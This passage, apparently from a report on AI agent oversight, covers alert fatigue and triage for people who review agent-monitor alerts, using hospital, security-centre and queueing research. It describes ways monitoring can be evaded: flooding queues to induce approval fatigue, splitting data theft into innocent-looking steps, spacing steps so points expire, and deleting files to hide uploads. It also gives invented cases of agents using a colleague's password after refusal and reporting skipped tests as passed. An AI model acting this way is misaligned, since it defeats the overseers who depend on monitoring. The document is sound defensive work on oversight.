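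Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They defined an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. By that definition, 87% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care and 99% of those on the ward were non-actionable. The researchers then timed how long nurses took to check on a child after a potentially critical alarm went off with no clinician in the room.

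| Non-actionable alarms from the same child in the past two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the typical response was ten times slower after 80 or more needless alarms than after fewer than 30. On the ward, the typical response hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The bottom row includes only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and the study was too small to adjust for how ill the children or how busy the nurses were.

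Bonafide's team then ran a larger study with 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or one in 235. In an analysis that considered several factors together, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours was not associated with response time. The larger study therefore did not replicate the team's earlier finding, which is the best-known hospital evidence for short-term alarm fatigue.

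### Wrong alerts and correct alerts about harmless events

Work in security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks, is closer to reviewing agents, because the analysts also work through alerts on a screen. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The analysts complained of huge numbers of false positives, but most of these were what the researchers call benign triggers, meaning that the software had correctly detected an event that had a legitimate explanation.

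Agent monitors produce both incorrect alerts and correct alerts about harmless events. If a monitor mistakes a dangerous command quoted in a manual for one that the agent ran, the alert is incorrect. If it reports that an agent deleted a database, and the user had asked for that, the alert is correct but the event is harmless. A more accurate monitor would fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires knowing what the user authorised, which may not be in the transcript.

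In the 2015 hospital study, 75.6% of intensive care alarms about patients' condition were correct, but only 12.9% were actionable. Eliminating every incorrect alarm would have raised the actionable share to only about 17% in intensive care, and from 1.0% to 2.6% on the ward.

*Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) reviews published research and discusses both the volume of alerts and the high share of false ones as causes of alert fatigue. The two usually rise together when somebody lowers a threshold, so it is hard to tell from a busy security centre which one causes the fatigue.

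### Do people tire, or do they learn?

One explanation for alert fatigue is that people tire, because each alert uses up some attention and leaves less for the next. The other is that people learn how often alerts are real and adjust their effort to match. Under the second explanation, a nurse who walks slowly to an alarm that is false 99 times in 100 is behaving sensibly, since she has other patients to look after.

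The two accounts make different predictions. Suppose a reviewer receives 400 alerts a week, 20 of them real, and her manager gives half of them to a colleague, leaving her with 200 alerts, 10 of them real. Her work should improve if the problem was tiredness, but not if it was that she had learned that only 5% of alerts are real, because that share is unchanged. If the manager instead removes 200 false alerts, precision doubles to 10%, and both accounts predict an improvement.

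The 2017 hospital study is the most useful evidence here, because it measured several factors at once. The times are adjusted medians.

| Faster response when | Time | Otherwise | Account it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm signals a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min | Learning |
| An earlier alarm had needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min | Learning |
| No family member is in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min | Learning |
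| The nurse has only one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min | Tiredness, or simply workload |
| The nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min | Either |

Nurses seem to estimate how likely an alarm is to matter and respond accordingly. They did this well, responding to the actionable alarms in less than a minute on average, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* The laboratory results also fit this account. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, the difference in reliance was already present in the first block of trials with cues, when participants had had little time to become exhausted.

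But learning that alarms rarely matter can't explain all of the slowdown. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that response times rose by 15% with every hour of a nurse's shift, which more than doubles them over six hours. There is no obvious reason for alarms to become less reliable during a shift. The researchers also suggested that years of exposure may matter more than the previous two hours. New nurses may have been faster for that reason, or because they hadn't yet learned how rarely alarms matter.

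There is little direct evidence that alarms tire people. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German hospital and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. The sample was small, and the nurses rated their own alarm fatigue. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue.

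Breaks, shorter shifts, rotation and more staff are remedies for fatigue, but if reviewers have learned to expect false alarms, the organisation has to make alerts more precise or give reviewers information that helps them tell which are real. The evidence favours starting with precision, since a rested reviewer who knows that 99% of alerts are false still has good reason to hurry through them. Limiting reviewers' hours on the queue is also worthwhile, given the effect of long shifts.

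Learning does not guarantee good decisions, however. Some people respond to about the same share of alarms as are real, which psychologists call probability matching. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described it for alarms in 1995. A reviewer who did this would open 5% of alerts because 5% are real. That is a poor policy if she can't tell the alerts apart, because all of them are worth opening at the earlier cutoff of 0.5%, and none are at a cutoff above 5%. The students in Meyer's 2001 study made a different mistake. They adjusted only partly to how valid the warnings were and kept responding to ones that carried no information.

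Reviewers can also misjudge the monitor's precision. Suppose 60 of 160 alerts are real, but the reviewer recognises only 40 of them and closes the other 20 as false. Based on her own verdicts, she would estimate precision at 25% instead of 37.5%. If she then reads less carefully, she will miss more real alerts, and the monitor will look even worse to her. Nurses and the students in these experiments often found out quickly when they had been wrong, but a reviewer who dismisses a harmful agent session may never find out.

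### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is a similar problem among people who answer an agent's permission prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it among the weaknesses of current human oversight. Anthropic's test, in which most testers let a dangerous command through, is better evidence of it than the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users, because most of the prompts those users see are probably harmless.

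Even that result does not settle whether people tire or learn. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 15 seconds to read carefully, a user spends about four hours reading for every dangerous prompt. That might be a waste of time on a throwaway test project, but it is worth spending on a machine that holds the passwords to a company's live systems.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. These users may have learned that watching for trouble is a better use of their attention than answering every prompt.

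Mitchell and colleagues make a broader claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more industrial machines do, the less their operators practise, so operators are least prepared when they have to take over. Similarly, they argue, people who leave work to agents gradually lose the skill to judge it and begin to rely on shortcuts. The paper cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Tests can pass even when something has gone wrong, as they did in the invented session with the leaked customer file.

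The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. This difference explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people would fail to adapt. The paper is a position paper without new experiments, and much of its evidence on lost skills comes from people who use AI to do their own work, such as writing essays. A full-time reviewer gets plenty of practice at reading transcripts,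 so the greater risk is that she forgets how to do the programming or accounting they record.

Some of the paper's remedies address tiredness, such as enforced breaks, rotation and shifts. Others reduce needless requests by specifying what an agent may do without asking, having software check whatever needs no human judgement, and letting people review a finished batch of related actions together. The paper also suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. This is a useful warning sign, but the same pattern would appear if reviewers had correctly learned to recognise harmless cases. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the metric.

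If reviewers' attention declines as they read more alerts, asking for more review can make an organisation less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model of a reviewer who tires, not from a study of real reviewers. In the example month, the top 160 alerts contain 60 harmful sessions, and the next 340 may contain only one more. If reviewers recognise 90% of harmful sessions when they read only the top 160, they find 54. If reading all 500 lowers that rate to 80%, they find only about 49 of 61. They find fewer than 54 once the rate drops below about 88.5%, a fall of only 1.5 percentage points. But if the next 340 contained 30 harmful sessions, the maximum possible, reviewers would find more by reading all 500 at any rate above 60%.

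An attacker could also cause fatigue on purpose. The Singapore Consensus mentions work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to induce approval fatigue. Similar attacks could work on a review queue. An attacker who ran 1,000 harmless sessions that looked suspicious enough to trigger alerts would reduce precision in the example month from 37.5% to about 5%. Reviewers who learned to dismiss those sessions would probably also dismiss a harmful one that resembled them.

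### How far the hospital evidence applies to a text queue

Bedside alarms interrupt nurses who are busy, often in another room, so their response times include finishing a task and walking down a corridor. Alerts about finished agent sessions wait in a queue, and a delay of ten minutes rarely matters. It matters more whether the reviewer reads the relevant steps and reaches the right verdict. The hospital studies of response time did not measure this, so their figures can't be used to predict how many harmful sessions a reviewer will miss.

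A nurse can leave an alarm unanswered until it stops by itself, but a reviewer usually has to close each alert. The reviewer is therefore more likely to mark an alert "harmless" too quickly, and the records don't distinguish that verdict from a careful one.

The laboratory evidence on trust applies more directly, since the effect on reliance also appeared with silent cues. But half of the trials in those experiments contained a real problem, and the students worked for less than a day. Security analysts have the most similar job, and the distinction between wrong alerts and harmless events applies almost unchanged to agents. However, Alahmadi and colleagues recorded what analysts said about their work, not how their accuracy changed as false alerts accumulated. An organisation could measure this in its own reviewers by giving comparable groups the same harmful sessions mixed with different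 numbers of false alerts, then comparing how many of the harmful sessions each group recognises.

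## Removing and grouping alerts before a person sees them

An organisation can reduce the number of alerts reviewers see without changing the monitor, by running software between the two that merges, delays or drops alerts. Merging can keep all the information, but dropping always hides some, so a claim of "90% fewer alerts" means little without knowing how the software achieved it.

### Forty alerts from one session

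Suppose an agent has to update a company's website, but the system that stores the code refuses the upload because only two engineers may change the live version. The agent keeps trying, and the monitor raises 40 alerts in 17 minutes. Software that merges alerts from the same session about the same target could turn them into one case:

| Field | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Most serious step | 14:16: tried the upload with an engineer's password, refused |
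| Count | 40 attempts to change the live version, all refused |
| First and last attempt | 14:02 and 14:19 |
| Variants | 37 plain attempts, 2 that would have overwritten earlier work, 1 with the engineer's password |

Reviewing the alerts separately at 20 minutes each would take over 13 hours, but a reviewer would soon notice the pattern and close the rest unread, probably including the one about the password. Merging the alerts saves time and makes the serious step easier to find.

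This depends on how the software merges alerts. If it drops all but the first as duplicates, the reviewer sees one ordinary refused upload. Averaging the severity of all 40 would hide the password almost as well, so a case should take the severity of its worst step. It should also reopen when a more severe alert arrives. Otherwise, a reviewer who decides the agent is persistent but harmless and closes the case at 14:10 won't see the attempt at 14:16.

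Software can also merge alerts across sessions. If a wrong setting blocks 200 agents on the same morning, one case about the setting is more useful than 200 about the agents. But if the software matches alerts only by their error message, the reviewer won't see that one of those agents used somebody's password.

### Waiting for an alert to clear

A short delay suppresses alerts about problems that go away by themselves. Hospitals use delays for alarms about blood oxygen, which often sound because a patient moved. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* (Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully, 2016) replayed 962 patient records with different settings. When the alarm sounded after 15 seconds below 90% oxygen saturation, 70.7% of alarms were for drops that lasted less than a minute. Lowering the limit to 88% and lengthening the delay to 25 seconds removed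 62% of the alarms, and brief drops caused 26.7% of those that remained.

Simulations like this show which alarms would not have sounded, but not what would have happened to the patients. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that delaying alarms by ten more seconds would cut low-oxygen alarms by 42%, but calls its estimates hypothetical maximums because nobody knows which patients would have got worse. An alarm may also have cleared because a nurse intervened. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021) watched for an hour and found that 3 of 131 alarms that stopped by themselves had needed intervention.

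A fixed delay also holds back alarms about sudden, severe drops. Some patient monitors therefore base the delay on how far a reading is past its limit and for how long, as *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* describes.

Delaying an alert to see whether the problem resolves itself suits only some agent activity. If an agent saves a password in a shared file and removes it three steps later, before anyone else has opened the file, the system can reasonably clear the alert. But if the agent uploads customer data to a public site and deletes the file a minute later, somebody may already have a copy. A rule that clears the alert once the file is gone would also clear it when an agent deleted the file to hide the upload.

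### Limits fitted to the patient or the task

In the records that Lansdowne and colleagues studied, 10% of patients accounted for 57.4% of the overall alarm rate at the original settings. Adjusting the alarm limits for those patients could remove many alarms without changing anyone else's settings. Similarly, an organisation could tell the monitor that one agent's job is to clear out test databases, so that the monitor raises alerts about that agent only when the agent deletes something elsewhere.

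An adjusted limit can classify a real problem as normal. If the software learns what is usual from an agent's own history, an agent that has always copied customer data to the wrong place will never look unusual. Limits also go out of date. Lansdowne and colleagues found that, among patients who had at least one three-hour period with frequent alarms, nearly half had few alarms for more than 80% of their stay. An exemption for an agent should therefore cover a named task and expire when that task ends.

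### What the hospital studies measured

Boston Medical Center made one of the largest reductions in alarms, described by Whalen and colleagues in 2014. Its heart monitors had sounded low-level warnings that stopped by themselves, so nurses often waited for them to stop. According to ECRI's *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms*, the hospital replaced some warnings with silent messages and raised those about heart rate to crisis level. Nurses then had to respond to every heart rate alarm by treating the patient or adjusting the limits with a second nurse's approval. The hospital also widened the default heart rate limits from 50–120 to 45–130 beats a minute and changed patients' electrodes daily.

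*Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms by 89%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that audible alarms fell from 87,823 to 9,967 a week. Some of those alarms became silent messages, so the total number of notices fell by less. The trial also changed several things at once, on one unit for six weeks, with no comparison group. But the crisis-level rule is worth copying, because it required nurses to deal with the cause of an alarm instead of waiting for it to stop. A triage interface could similarly require a reviewer to correct the agent's instructions or permissions when closing the case of the 40 refused uploads.

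*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, by Paine, Goel and colleagues, includes eight studies of ways to reduce alarms, published up to April 2015. Each took place in a single hospital, and five combined several measures. The table shows four of the eight, including the Boston study, and the later study by McCauley and colleagues.

| Setting and change | Effect on alarms | Effect on patients |
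|---|---|---|
| Recovery unit, randomised trial: oxygen limit of 85% instead of 90% | 61% fewer | Significantly more episodes of low blood oxygen |
| Boston heart unit: new levels, wider limits, daily electrodes | 89% fewer audible alarms | No adverse events attributed to the change |
| Adult ward: wider limits and delays, with monitoring for all patients | 4 per patient per day afterwards, no earlier figure | Fewer rescues and transfers to intensive care |
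| Children's ward: wider limits, delays, daily electrodes, earlier end to monitoring | Fewer, but no statistical test | No missed sudden deterioration |
| Newborn intensive care: wider limits, longer delays, new sensor | 64% fewer self-clearing oxygen alarms | Time in the target oxygen range unchanged at 50% |

Only one of the five studies was a randomised trial, and it found a harm. The adult ward's better results may come from monitoring more patients rather than from the alarm settings. Paine and colleagues called alarm delays and wider limits "promising but still unproven". They counted four studies as having a lower risk of bias, and the Boston study was not among them. To qualify, a study had to account for patient numbers, test its results statistically, check that staff had carried out the changes and report safety outcomes.

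Reducing alarms did not always help staff. In the newborn unit, 83% of staff said before the changes that alarms disrupted care, and 85% said so afterwards, though the project had targeted only one type of alarm. A pilot project in a heart and transplant unit found that changing default alarm settings and giving staff standard training were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue (*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*). A 2018 review by Winters and colleagues (abstract reproduced by IVTeam) found that most interventions reduced alarms but that no study measured alarm fatigue directly. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, October 2026) still found little direct evidence on whether such changes help staff watch over patients, or whether the improvements last.

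### Tracing what led to an alert

Two alerts can look identical until someone checks what happened before and after. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a receptionist who installs malware disguised as a PDF reader. The malware triggers an alert by connecting to other computers in the company, and so does the diagnostic tool that technical support later runs on her slow machine.

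NoDoze traces the chain of events that led to and followed each alert. It scores each event by how rarely it has occurred in the company, then combines the scores. The support tool's chain consists of everyday commands and scores low, while the malware's chain includes a printing service that starts encrypting files, which had never happened at the company.

The researchers tested NoDoze for five days on 191 computers at NEC Labs America. Existing security software raised 364 alerts, of which 50 came from simulated attacks and 314 were false. A cutoff that kept all 50 true alerts removed 84% of the false ones, which raised the share of alerts that were true from 14% to about 50%. But the researchers chose this cutoff after they knew which alerts were true. Even with a cutoff fixed in advance, losing none of 50 true alerts could still mean losing up to about 6% of them in the long run.

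A similar tool for agents could separate an upload that the user requested from one the agent made after its upload to the internal drive was refused. But rarity may be a poor guide to harm by agents. They often get tasks nobody has given them before, and thousands of copies of the same model may take the same harmful shortcut, making it look normal. NoDoze counts an event only once per computer per day, so that an attacker cannot make it look common by repeating it. That wouldn't help if many agents on many computers repeated the event.

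### Adding up weak signals

Security teams also use risk-based alerting, which assigns points to each suspicious event and alerts a person only when the total for one user or computer passes a limit. This could catch an agent that smuggles out a customer list in three steps that each look innocent. Reading the list might add two points, compressing it under a misleading name three, and uploading it four. With a limit of eight, the system would alert a person only after all three steps.

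Suppose each of these steps occurs in 2% of harmless sessions. Alerting on a single step would produce 20,000 false alerts per million harmless sessions. If the steps were independent, all three would occur together in eight of those sessions. The real number would be higher, because some legitimate jobs, such as a nightly backup, combine similar steps.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, were the first to systematically test the method. They ranked the alerts in eight data sets by a weighted mix of five signals: severity, how many alerts came from the same machine, how many different kinds those included, how rare each kind was and how irregularly it occurred. They set the weights for each data set using the other seven. The average AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity alone (0.5 is chance).

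The best single signal was the number of different kinds of alert from one machine within about an hour. Rarity did no better than chance on average. Its results varied widely, with an AUROC of 0.99 on the data set with the smallest share of true alerts and 0.40 on the one with the next smallest. (NoDoze measures the rarity of whole chains of events, so this result does not contradict it.)

The data set with the smallest share of true alerts had 44 among 9,186. If analysts read only the top tenth, they would see 43 of the 44 with the combined ranking and about 29 if they sorted by severity. But only about 5% of the alerts in the combined ranking's top tenth would be true. Seven of the eight data sets used simulated users, whose behaviour may be easier to tell from an attack.

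The ranking worked well only when it used alerts from both before and after the one being scored. When it used only earlier alerts, the average AUROC fell to 0.75, barely better than ranking by severity alone. This is a serious drawback for stopping an agent during a session, but not for reviewing finished sessions.

Points can also cause false alarms and miss serious incidents. A customer who runs 10,000 sessions a month will eventually pass any fixed total. An agent that wipes a production database in one step may earn points only once, so very serious steps should trigger an alert whatever the total. An attacker who knows the rules could also space out the steps so that the early points expire, although Uetz and colleagues note that a single step often triggers several rules at once.

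### A second automated check

Another option is to have a second program judge each alert before a person does. The security company Sophos trained one on its analysts' past verdicts. It uses more than 200 features of each alert, according to Sophos AI's *That Escalated Quickly* (2021). A later paper of the same title (Gelman, Taoufiq and colleagues, 2023) reports that the program suppressed 54% of false positives while keeping 95.1% of real alerts, and cut response time for incidents that needed action by 22.9%.

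Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how busy the reviewers are. At the high threshold in the example month, reviewers had time for all 160 alerts. A check with the same error rates would leave about 103, saving time reviewers didn't need and losing three of the 60 harmful sessions. At the low threshold, it would reduce 10,089 alerts to about 4,700. Reviewers who picked 500 of those at random would find about nine harmful sessions, compared with 4.5 without the check, but they would find far more by sorting the original alerts by score.

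A program that learns from verdicts also learns the reviewers' mistakes. If tired analysts have been closing real alerts of one kind as false, the program will start to suppress that kind, and analysts will no longer see those alerts to correct it. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes a system that uses how analysts recently treated other alerts from the same internet address. This helps it adapt quickly, but it also means a run of careless verdicts could quickly affect its results.

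A second check that reads only the same transcript as the first can remove incorrect alerts, but not correct alerts about actions that somebody authorised elsewhere. Research on hospital alarm software has a similar gap. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* reviewed 69 publications and found that most tried to remove technically false alarms rather than correct alarms that needed no action.

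### How many alerts are too many

Industrial control rooms have limits on how many alarms an operator should receive. The main guides are Publication 191 from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, and the American standard ISA-18.2. ABB, which makes control systems, lists EEMUA's targets as less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. About 5% of alarms should have high priority and 15% medium. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives 12 an hour as the most an operator can manage in the long run, and says such targets rest largely on companies' practical experience.

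Many plants have missed these targets. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that about a third of 37 operator consoles received fewer than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and about another quarter received one or two.

These numbers are too high for people who review agents. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each session can handle three alerts an hour, half of EEMUA's limit for steady operation. But the guides' definition of an alarm suits agent review well. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, the guides define an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act. An alert that nobody could act on should go into a log.

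The guides also define a burst of alarms, or alarm flood, as a period with more alarms than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Reviewers who can handle 500 alerts a month might receive 500 and still have a serious problem if 300 of them arrive on the afternoon when somebody breaks a permission setting.

### When the suppressed alert was the real one

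Suppression may hide an important alert. The randomised trial with more episodes of low oxygen and the 5% of real alerts that the Sophos program lost give this concern some support. But people also miss alerts that nobody suppressed. When thieves stole 40 million card records from the retailer Target in 2013, the company's security staff had received numerous alerts but, according to Hassan and colleagues, classed them as false positives because similar alerts were common. A filter that loses 5% of real alerts may still be the better choice if reviewers would otherwise never open half of the real alerts.

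A suppression rule misses the same kind of harm every time, whereas an overloaded reviewer who misses one alert may catch the next one like it. For example, a rule that drops all alerts about refused commands will hide every agent that tries someone else's password and is refused, for as long as the rule exists.

The usual reply is to log suppressed alerts and have people check a sample. A log that names the rule behind each suppressed alert is clearly worth keeping, because after an incident staff can find the rule responsible and search for other cases it hid. Sampling is a weaker safeguard because it can expose a rule that is badly wrong but will usually miss one that hides a few serious cases. At the low threshold, the second check would suppress about 5,400 alerts, four or five of them harmful, and a random sample of 300 would usually contain none of those. Finding none would show only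 that the harmful share is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to about 54 harmful sessions.

An organisation can also test a rule before switching it on by running it on every session that reviewers have confirmed as harmful. If the rule would have hidden any of them, it needs narrowing. The test takes almost no effort, but it can't show how the rule would handle a kind of harm that nobody has found yet. Moving doubtful alerts to the bottom of the queue is therefore safer than removing them, as long as reviewers work from the top.

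## Ordering the queue and assigning reviewers

Moving an alert to the bottom of the queue has the same effect as removing it if reviewers never get that far. A suspicion score estimates only how likely a session is to be harmful, but an alert's position should also depend on how much damage the session could do, whether that damage can be reversed, and how much time remains to prevent it.

Suppose four alerts are waiting, listed here in order of arrival with invented figures. A review prevents the damage only if it finishes before the time runs out.

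| Alert | Probability of harm | Damage at stake | Time left | Review time | Expected harm averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent merged unreviewed code that will soon go live | 30% | $4,000 | 90 min | 20 min | $60 |
| Agent put customer data on a page that will soon go public | 20% | $30,000 | 55 min | 30 min | $200 |
| Agent reported a skipped test as passed | 90% | $200 | 5 days | 10 min | $18 |
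| Agent scheduled the deletion of the only backups | 5% | $100,000 | 30 min | 10 min | $500 |

The last column is probability times damage, divided by review time. A reviewer who takes the alerts in order of arrival saves the customer data but reaches the backups too late, and averts $7,380 of expected harm. Starting with the highest score averts only $1,380 here, because the reviewer begins with the skipped test and misses both expensive deadlines. Working down from the highest figure in the last column meets every deadline and averts $12,380.

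Social media companies have made a similar change. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes how the company moved from reviewing reported posts in chronological order to ranking them by how fast they spread, how severe the harm is and how likely they are to break the rules. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says its reviewers had spent too much time on minor or clearly unfounded reports.

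Ranking cases by harm averted per minute still ignores how much harm waiting would do. If the backups were not due to be deleted until Friday, that alert would still top the list, even though leaving it until the afternoon would do no harm. Queueing theory has two standard rules that account for waiting. The cμ rule multiplies the harm done by each hour of waiting (c) by the rate at which a reviewer can finish such cases (μ), and works well when every case eventually gets reviewed. The cμ/θ rule suits overloaded queues, where many cases leave unreviewed. It replaces c with c/θ, the total harm a case would still cause if nobody ever reviewed it, where θ is the rate at which cases leave unreviewed.

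*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) shows that both rules can go wrong when future costs are uncertain. In its example, one text post and one video arrive each period, and reviewers can check one item per period. An unreviewed text costs 2 per period for five periods. An unreviewed video costs 3 in its first period, and is then equally likely to cost nothing more or to cost 6 in each of the next four periods. Both rules always pick the new video, so every text goes unreviewed, at a cost of 10 per period. If reviewers instead wait one period to see whether each video takes off, and check a text when it doesn't, the average cost falls to 8 per period.

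Gocmen and colleagues turned this into a ranking that caps the predicted future views of each post, so that posts with a tiny chance of enormous popularity don't dominate the queue. They simulated it using the view counts of 14,041 YouTube videos and made-up probabilities of rule-breaking, assuming enough reviewers to check 1% to 20% of the posts. It needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours than ranking by recent or predicted views to get the same result. Agent monitoring has no equivalent of a view count, so future damage would be much more of a guess. Waiting for more evidence also makes sense only while the agent's actions are easy to reverse.

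### Why a nearly full queue fails

In the simplest queueing model, one reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, and both the arrivals and the review times vary randomly. The average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is then

time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

The example budget of 500 reviews a month is about 25 per working day. With 20 arrivals a day, a case takes 0.2 days on average. With 24, it takes one day, so 20% more work makes the delay five times as long. With 25, the backlog tends to grow indefinitely.

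This happens because reviewers can't use quiet hours to work through alerts that haven't arrived yet. If a faulty permission setting produces 30 extra alerts one afternoon, a team that can handle five cases a day beyond its usual load clears them in about six days, while a team that can handle only one extra case a day needs about 30. Agent alerts probably come in bursts like this more often than the model assumes, so real delays would be longer.

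Sorting the queue changes which cases wait longest, but not the average wait if all kinds of case take equally long to review. Suppose 4 of the 24 daily alerts are urgent and go to the front. In the same model, they take about 43 minutes on average, including the review, and the other 20 take nearly 1.2 days. The overall average is still one day. Urgent cases can therefore be handled quickly even when the queue is nearly full, as long as they are few and are correctly ranked as urgent.

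Each review also delays the alerts behind it. *Queue & AI* (2026) derives a rule for people who check AI drafts, in which the probability of error needed to justify a check rises with congestion and falls as missed errors become more harmful. Congestion also raises the earlier cutoff of 0.5% for a $20 review. If ten alerts are waiting and delaying each one causes $2 of preventable harm, the review costs $40 in total and the cutoff doubles to 1%.

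*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a system passes a language model's doubtful answers to human experts, the best cutoff for passing one on depends on the current backlog and the time remaining. In a simulation with medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts finished each question before the next arrived, but it made a large difference once they fell behind.

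### Spare capacity and cases nobody reaches

To keep delays short, an organisation has to leave reviewers some time when they are not handling new alerts. Capacity for 25 alerts a day when 20 are expected is a reasonable start. Reviewers can spend the spare fifth of their time on work they can drop at once, such as second readings. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and risk tier, and tracking how long requests have been waiting.

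Spare capacity does not help when far more alerts arrive than reviewers can handle. At the low threshold in the example month, reviewers will never see most alerts, however the queue is ordered, so the organisation needs to decide what happens to the alerts nobody reviews.

An expiry rule should depend on what a review could still achieve. Once an agent has deleted backups, a review can't save them, but it can still find the permission that allowed the deletion, so the alert should move down the queue rather than disappear. When the alert does expire, the record should say "not reviewed" instead of "harmless". Otherwise the monitor will look less accurate than it is, and any software that learns from the verdicts will learn that such sessions are safe. For the most serious alerts, it is better to have an automatic response, such as disabling a public link, if nobody opens the alert in time.

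Leaving cases unreviewed also distorts what the organisation knows. In the system that Saketos and colleagues studied, nobody finds out whether an answer was right unless an expert reviews it. A few lucky early results can make one type of answer look reliable, so experts never see that type again and the mistake persists. Their algorithm therefore assumes the worst about any type with few verdicts. Similarly, if reviewers have judged only three alerts of one kind, and found them all harmless, that kind should get a few more reviews than those verdicts alone would justify.

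### What the first tier decides

Security operations centres divide the work into tiers. According to *SAIBERSOC* (2020), tier 1 analysts evaluate incoming alerts to identify possible attacks, and tier 2 decides how to contain an attack and recover from it. Tier 3 develops tailored responses when an attack threatens critical operations. *Ask Me Anything* (2017), a study of security workers, reports that tier 1 analysts have about a year's experience.

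An unnecessary escalation takes some of a colleague's time, but an alert that tier 1 wrongly closes usually gets no further review. Tier 1 should therefore escalate when in doubt, though not so often that the second queue fills up. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which examines language models in the tier 1 role, says that existing automated approaches have not reliably kept both error rates low.

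Whether tiers help depends on how well the alerts are ranked. Suppose the organisation splits its 10,000 monthly minutes of review so that tier 1 spends 5 minutes on each of 1,000 alerts and tier 2 spends 40 minutes on each of the 125 that tier 1 passes on. If reviewers draw alerts at random from the low threshold's 10,089, the 1,000 contain about nine harmful sessions, compared with 4.5 in the 500 alerts a single tier could review. Even if tier 1 wrongly closes a tenth of the harmful sessions, tiers nearly double the number that get a thorough review. But if reviewers start with the highest scores, the first 500 alerts contain about 61 harmful sessions and the first 1,000 about 63. Tier 1 would wrongly close about six, leaving 57 for tier 2, so a single tier would do better.

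Passing tickets between tiers also loses context. *Ask Me Anything* found that tier 1 analysts want a few facts that settle whether to escalate and are frustrated by large amounts of data, whereas tier 3 analysts want as much as possible. A ticket with enough detail for the person who writes it may therefore have too little for the person who receives it. The ticket may also leave out part of the reasoning. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers who worked inside a security operations centre found that analysts collected evidence from several systems, but the final decision depended on local knowledge.

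A useful handoff includes the steps the first-tier reviewer read, the innocent explanations she ruled out and the question she could not answer. For example, she might know that the finance team exports customer records on the last Friday of each month, and notice that this export happened on a Tuesday. If she writes only "unusual export, please check", her colleague has to work that out again, or mistakes the export for a routine finance job and closes the case.

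### One reader or two

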